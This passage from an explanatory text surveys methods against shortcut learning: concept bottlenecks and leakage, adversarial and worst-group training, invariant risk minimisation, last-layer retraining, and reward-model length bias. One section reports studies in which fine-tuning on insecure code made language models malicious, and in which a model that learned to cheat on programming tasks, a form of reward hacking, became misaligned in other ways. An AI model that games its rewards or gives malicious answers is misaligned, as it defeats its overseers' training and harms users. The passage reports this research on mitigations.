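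The concepts also gave some protection against a shortcut. Koh and colleagues pasted each bird species onto its own type of background for training and reassigned the backgrounds for the test. The ordinary network mislabelled 62.7% of the test pictures and the joint model 48.2%. Many species share a wing colour, so each colour appeared against many backgrounds in training, and the background was a poor guide to wing colour. This protection depends on the choice of concepts. If only one species had webbed feet and it always appeared on water, the first stage could predict webbed feet by detecting water.

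### How leakage happens

A bottleneck is meant to ensure that the label depends only on the named concepts. But its first stage usually outputs numbers, not a plain yes or no, and these can carry extra information about the label. Researchers call this *leakage*.

Suppose a cow detector's bottleneck has a single concept, horns. In the training pictures, half the horned animals are cows and half are goats, and no hornless animal is a cow. If the second stage received only whether an animal had horns, its accuracy on the horned animals could be no better than 50%, with a log loss of 0.693. Under joint training, the first stage can learn to output 0.95 for horned cows and 0.85 for horned goats. Both outputs correctly indicate horns, and the average concept loss on these pictures is 0.107. The second stage can then separate cows from goats perfectly with a threshold of 0.9. With λ = 0.01, the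 value Koh and colleagues used for birds, the concept loss adds only about 0.001 to the total, while the label loss can fall by almost 0.693.

This detector's decision depends on whatever separates 0.95 from 0.85, which could be grass, although anyone inspecting it would conclude that it recognises horns and decides by them. Correcting a score can even cause an error. If a user replaces a goat's 0.85 with the true value, 1, the score crosses the threshold and the detector calls the goat a cow.

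Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, found this kind of leakage in the X-ray models by allowing them only one concept at a time. Predictions from the concept's true value had errors of 0.59 to 0.80, depending on the concept. The joint models had errors of 0.44 to 0.50, close to the 0.42 they reached with all ten concepts, so the bottleneck was passing much more information than the concept itself. Independent and sequential models had errors closer to those for the true values. Margeloiu and colleagues suggest that independent training may be the only version that works as intended.

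Even a first stage that never sees the final label can leak information. In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) trained a first stage to predict whether a handwritten digit was a 4 and whether it was a 5, using pictures that included neither. The correct answer was always no, so it gave no information about whether a digit was odd or even. Yet a second stage trained on the predicted probabilities identified digits as odd or even with 69% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. The probability of a 4 depends on how far the picture lies from the boundary between 4s and other digits, so it partly reflects the digit's appearance. For example, a 9 looks more like a 4 than a 0 does.

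A natural remedy is to add an unnamed unit for whatever the concepts leave out. Mahinpei and colleagues tested this with a label that depended on three independent concepts, only two of which were named in the bottleneck. The extra unit did not reliably learn the third concept, and the named units still carried information about it. Rounding every concept to yes or no reduces the extra information that gets through but doesn't eliminate it. On simple data, a modest number of random yes-or-no concepts can together reveal a good deal about each picture.

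### Closing the leak or allowing it

The usual concept loss requires each score to contain its concept but lets it contain other information too. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) adds a penalty to discourage this. For a yes-or-no concept, the penalty pulls the score towards 3 when the concept is present and −3 when it is absent. If the concept is "has horns", horned cows and horned goats then get nearly the same score, and random noise in the scores hides small differences between them.

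They measured leakage by estimating how much the scores reduce uncertainty about properties that the concepts leave out. The table compares an ordinary bottleneck with one trained under the strongest penalty. MPI3D contains pictures of simple objects on a robot arm, and CUB is the bird collection.

| Data set | Leakage, ordinary | Leakage, with penalty | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, with penalty |
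|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPI3D | 28.1% | 0.0% | 99.9% | 24.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 18.5% | 17.6% | 73.8% | 70.5% |
| CUB | 3.8% | 2.4% | 77.6% | 73.5% |

The collapse in accuracy on MPI3D means the penalty worked. The task was to name the object's shape from concepts that carry little information about shape, so most of the ordinary model's accuracy had come from leakage. On CIFAR-10, where the pictures vary much more, the penalty removed hardly any leakage. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) uses a related penalty and reports that accuracy rises steadily as users correct more groups of concepts. Models with strictly yes-or-no concepts started with far lower accuracy and gained less from the first few corrections.

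A low leakage score isn't enough reason to choose a model. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) compared four types of concept model on leakage, which it measured as how much more a model's predicted concepts reveal about the label than the true concepts do. One type scored almost zero, but only because it predicts the label from the image instead of from its concepts.

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that some leakage is necessary because real lists of concepts are almost always incomplete. With only 22 concepts for the birds, a leak-free model was right 47.6% of the time, while one with 500 additional unnamed units was right 73.3% of the time. The second model was also trained to lower its label loss when the true concepts replace all the predicted ones, so that users' corrections would remain effective. Its concept predictions were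 about as accurate as the first model's. For each species, the two models shared an average of 4.3 of their five most heavily weighted units, about as many as two leak-free models trained with different random seeds.

But users will rarely correct every concept. Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*, trained bird models with 50 concepts and corrected them one at a time in random order. Even with Espinosa Zarlenga's extra loss term, the average loss rose above its uncorrected level at some point in 91.2% of these sequences. Adding a penalty for each individual correction that raises the loss reduced this to 51.4%. The harm was small even without the new penalty. The largest increase in loss in a sequence averaged 0.0054 without it and 0.0004 with it.

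Both of these loss terms make the predicted label depend properly on the named concepts, but neither limits what else it depends on. A cow detector with 500 unnamed units can use grass through those units as easily as an ordinary network can. Its users can correct mistakes, but they can't be sure that the answer depends on the cow.

### Training against small changes

Adversarial training needs no concept labels. The designers specify a set Δ of changes that should never affect the answer, usually all changes below a certain size, and minimise

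E[ max ℓ(f(x + δ), y) ],

where the maximum is over all δ in Δ. At each step, the training program searches for the change that raises the loss most, then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the altered picture. If the search takes seven steps, a round of training takes roughly eight times as much computation as usual.

This objective directly penalises reliance on non-robust features. In the earlier example with 10,000 weak features, using them now raises the loss, so the best predictor uses only the robust feature, and its accuracy on unaltered cases falls by about four points. Real networks lose a similar amount, roughly five points in the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet comparisons described earlier.

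The evidence on whether the remaining features are closer to human ones is mixed. In *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) treat adversarial training as a way to build in a *prior*, a preference among features that exists before the network sees any data. They report that one can approximately reconstruct a picture from a robust network's representation, and directly visualise and manipulate its main features. Ordinary representations lack these properties.

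Comparisons with brains and with human perception are less encouraging. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) compared nine adversarially trained networks with recordings from the visual cortex of macaques. The networks resembled one another despite their different architectures, but did not resemble the monkeys' brains. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) compared the number of dimensions in the set of all images that a network assigns to a class with the number in the set that people would assign to the same class. Even highly robust networks had sets with far more dimensions than the human sets. Only the most robust networks came near the human figure, and only for some classes. Adversarial training seems to remove some features foreign to people without necessarily replacing them with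 the features people use.

Adversarial training also doesn't stop a network from relying on grass to recognise an animal, because it only covers imperceptible changes, and replacing a meadow with a beach is a visible one. In 2022, Mazda Moayeri and colleagues showed that adversarial training can even increase a network's reliance on backgrounds. If the network has to give up fine details of the animal, a large and stable background may become relatively more useful.

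### Giving the worst group more weight

Designers who can name the shortcut can write it into the loss. They divide the training pictures into groups, such as cows on grass, cows off grass, and pictures without cows with and without grass. They then minimise the average loss of whichever group is worst:

max over groups g of E[ ℓ(f(x), y) | g ].

In the earlier example of shape and background, the worst-group objective favours the predictor that uses shape alone. The predictor that uses both features has the lower average loss, but in the groups where the background misleads, its loss is 1.54, compared with 0.325 for shape alone.

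Large networks create a difficulty because they can fit every training picture. Once the loss is near zero in every group, the new objective no longer distinguishes between solutions. Sagawa and colleagues found this with Waterbirds, where worst-group training alone raised test accuracy in the worst group from 60.0% to 76.9%. Accuracy reached 84.6% when they also kept the weights small, which made memorising the exceptions harder. The method requires a group label for every training picture and does nothing for groups that the designers didn't define.

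### Looking for what stays the same

If designers can't name the shortcut but have data from several sources, they can use *invariant risk minimisation*, which Martin Arjovsky and colleagues proposed in 2019. It assumes that the concept's link with the label is the same in every source, while the shortcut's link varies.

In their version of Colored-MNIST, a digit's shape indicated the right label 75% of the time everywhere. Its colour was right 90% of the time in one training source and 80% in the other. A model that uses shape should give its answer odds of 3 to 1 in both sources. A model that uses colour should give odds of 9 to 1 in the first and 4 to 1 in the second, so no single level of confidence suits both. The method penalises this mismatch. If Rₑ is the loss in source e and w multiplies the model's output, the objective is

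Σₑ [ Rₑ(f) + λ (dRₑ(w·f)/dw at w = 1)² ].

"Invariant Risk Minimization" trains a model on data from several sources and adds a second term to the loss. For each source, this term is zero only if making the model slightly more or less confident would not reduce the loss on that source. In an experiment with coloured digits, colour matched the label 80% or 90% of the time in the training sources, but only 10% of the time in the test. Ordinary training reached a test accuracy of 17.1%, and invariant training reached 66.9%. The best possible accuracy using shape alone was 75%.

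The sources have to differ in how well the shortcut feature predicts the label. If cows stand on grass equally often at every farm, grass passes the test for invariance as well as shape does. Elan Rosenfeld and colleagues proved in 2020 that, in a simple linear setting, designers can need more sources than there are shortcut features. They also proved that, in the nonlinear case, the method can fail badly on data unlike the training sources.

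### Retraining the last layer

A network that relies on grass may still have learned to detect cows. In that case the designers need only change how it weighs the two. In 2022, Polina Kirichenko and colleagues did this in three steps:

1. Train a network with the ordinary loss.
2. Collect a small set of pictures with equal numbers from every group.
3. Keep all the layers except the last, and train a new last layer on the small set.

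On Waterbirds, this raised accuracy in the worst group from 74.9% to 92.9%. (Their ordinary network already did better than Sagawa and colleagues'.) The method takes little compute, and only the small set needs group labels. It can't work if the earlier layers never learned the concept, as seems to have happened in Shah and colleagues' networks, which ignored every feature but the simplest. A selective probe can test beforehand whether the earlier layers learned the concept.

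The success of this method also suggests that ordinary training produces better features than one would infer from the model's answers. Pavel Izmailov and colleagues tested this in 2022 by training networks in various ways and then retraining the last layer of each. Plain loss minimisation produced features about as good as those from methods designed to improve accuracy on the worst-performing group. Architecture and pretraining affected the quality of the features more than the choice between these methods did.

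Other comparisons also favour the plain loss. In 2020, Ishaan Gulrajani and David Lopez-Paz tested many methods for generalising to new sources on seven image datasets, tuning all of them with equal care. None beat ordinary training by more than one percentage point on average. Even on Colored-MNIST, invariant training lost most of its advantage when they chose its settings using held-out data from the training sources. This is to be expected, because colour predicts the label better than shape does in those sources, so choosing settings by held-out accuracy favours models that rely on colour, which the new loss was meant to prevent.

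In 2021, Badr Youbi Idrissi and colleagues found that training on equal numbers of pictures from each group did about as well as more elaborate methods. This method keeps the ordinary loss but still uses group labels. The information in those labels apparently helped more than the form of the loss.

### Editing the examples

Designers can also create the missing examples. In 2019, Divyansh Kaushik and colleagues asked people to reverse the verdict of film reviews while changing as few words as possible. A word like "horror", which had indicated a bad review, then appeared in good ones too. A simple classifier trained on the original reviews correctly classified about 80% of unseen original reviews but only about half of the rewritten ones. When trained on both kinds, it correctly classified more than 80% of each.

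The edits help only with the features that editors leave unchanged when they reverse the label. Editors may also keep reversing labels in the same few ways. In 2020, William Huang and colleagues tried similar edits for natural language inference. Models trained on the edited examples generalised no better to other data sets than models trained on the same number of ordinary examples.

Designers can mark the parts of an image that matter to a robot's task. Sun, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Foveated Perception for Mitigating Shortcut Learning in Robotic Foundation Models*, trained a small network on human annotations to mark the robot and the objects relevant to an instruction. While fine-tuning a robot model, they added a loss term that penalised the squared difference between the model's attention and these marks. In simulated tests with unrelated objects scattered on the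 table, the model π0.5 succeeded at a coffee-making task in 58% of trials after ordinary fine-tuning and 85% with the new term. In the familiar scene, its success rate was 90% without the term and 92% with it.

This test suits the method well because the unrelated objects lie outside the marked regions. A model could still learn a shortcut inside those regions, such as the cup colour that Gerigk and colleagues' robot learned to follow.

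### Changing what fine-tuning teaches a language model

A language model can learn more from its fine-tuning data than the designers intended. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to write insecure code without warning the user. The models also gave malicious answers to unrelated questions. The training examples were consistent with both writing insecure code and being malicious in general, so the loss did not distinguish between the two.

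*Concept ablation fine-tuning*, which Helena Casademunt and colleagues introduced in 2025, blocks the unwanted explanation inside the network. Researchers first look for directions in the model's activity that represent the unwanted concept, for example with a sparse autoencoder. If v is such a direction, of length 1, they replace the activity h during fine-tuning with

h′ = h − (h·v)v,

which removes everything along v. The model can no longer lower its loss by strengthening that concept, so it has to learn the task in another way. After fine-tuning, the researchers stop removing anything. In the insecure-code experiment, this made malicious answers about ten times rarer without changing the training data. The method depends on recognising the right directions. If the model also stores the concept in a direction that the researchers missed, fine-tuning can still use it.

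*Inoculation prompting*, which two research groups described in October 2025, changes the instructions instead. Designers add a request for the unwanted behaviour to each prompt during fine-tuning, then leave it out when people use the model. In one demonstration, Daniel Tan and colleagues trained a model on answers in capitalised Spanish, with an instruction to speak Spanish. Without the instruction, the model answered in English but still in capitals. Because the instruction already led the model to answer in Spanish, training did less to make it speak Spanish in general.

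A month later, researchers at Anthropic applied the idea to a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks, which had made it misaligned in other ways. When they told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in those tasks, misaligned behaviour elsewhere fell by 75–90%, but the model still cheated on the training tasks more than 99% of the time. The instruction limited how far the behaviour spread without preventing the model from learning it, and a similar instruction might bring it out again. The method also requires designers to know what behaviour to ask for.

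### Reward models that prefer length

Companies often train chatbots to get high scores from a *reward model*, which predicts which answers people will prefer. The reward model learns from pairs in which someone chose one answer over another. If it gives the chosen answer the score r⁺ and the rejected one r⁻, the loss for the pair is

−ln σ(r⁺ − r⁻), where σ(m) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵐ).

If people tend to choose longer answers, a reward model can lower this loss by giving longer answers higher scores. In 2023, Prasann Singhal and colleagues trained chatbots with a reward for length alone, and this reproduced most of the improvement they got from real reward models.

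Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *DynaCF*, try to reduce such shortcuts with counterfactual answers. Using fixed rules, they rewrite the chosen answer to neutralise its formatting, wordiness, tone or stock phrases while keeping its content. During training, they measure how far each rewrite changes the margin r⁺ − r⁻, and add a penalty if the preference flips. With s for the resulting sensitivity, the pair's loss gets the weight

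w = max(0.1, 1 − s).

If removing the headings lowers the margin from 2.0 to 1.8, the pair keeps a weight of 0.8. If it lowers the margin from 1.0 to −0.2, the change of 1.2 is enough on its own to reduce the weight to the minimum of 0.1.

The most relevant result comes from the hard part of RM-Bench, which is a cue-conflict test for style because the better answer has the plainer style. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 50.0% for a reward model with 4 billion weights, and from 49.8% to 54.4% for one with 8 billion. Guessing would give 50%, so the smaller model no longer favoured the worse answers overall, but it did no better than chance.

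When Liu and colleagues measured sensitivity only once, before training, accuracy was 38.5%, lower than with no remedy. An untrained reward model has not yet learned the biases that the weights are meant to correct. The rules also cover only features of style that somebody thought to neutralise, so a rule about headings would not correct a reward model that gives higher scores to answers that agree with the user.

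### The information each method adds

The ordinary loss doesn't distinguish the intended concept from a shortcut that fits the labels equally well. These methods address this by adding information about which features should count, not by minimising the loss more effectively. Concept labels specify the properties the model should use to reach its answer, a limit on small changes specifies what should make no difference, and group labels identify which correlation to ignore. The methods protect only against the shortcuts that this information covers.

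Removing one shortcut can even strengthen another. In 2022, Zhiheng Li and colleagues built a set of car pictures with two shortcuts, the background and an object next to the car. Methods that reduced reliance on one of them often increased reliance on the other. A cow detector might likewise come to rely more on fences if its designers balance the training pictures for grass but most of the cows still stand near fences, because the fence would then be the easiest remaining way to lower the loss. The designers would need to test it on cows without fences, even if it passes every test involving grass.
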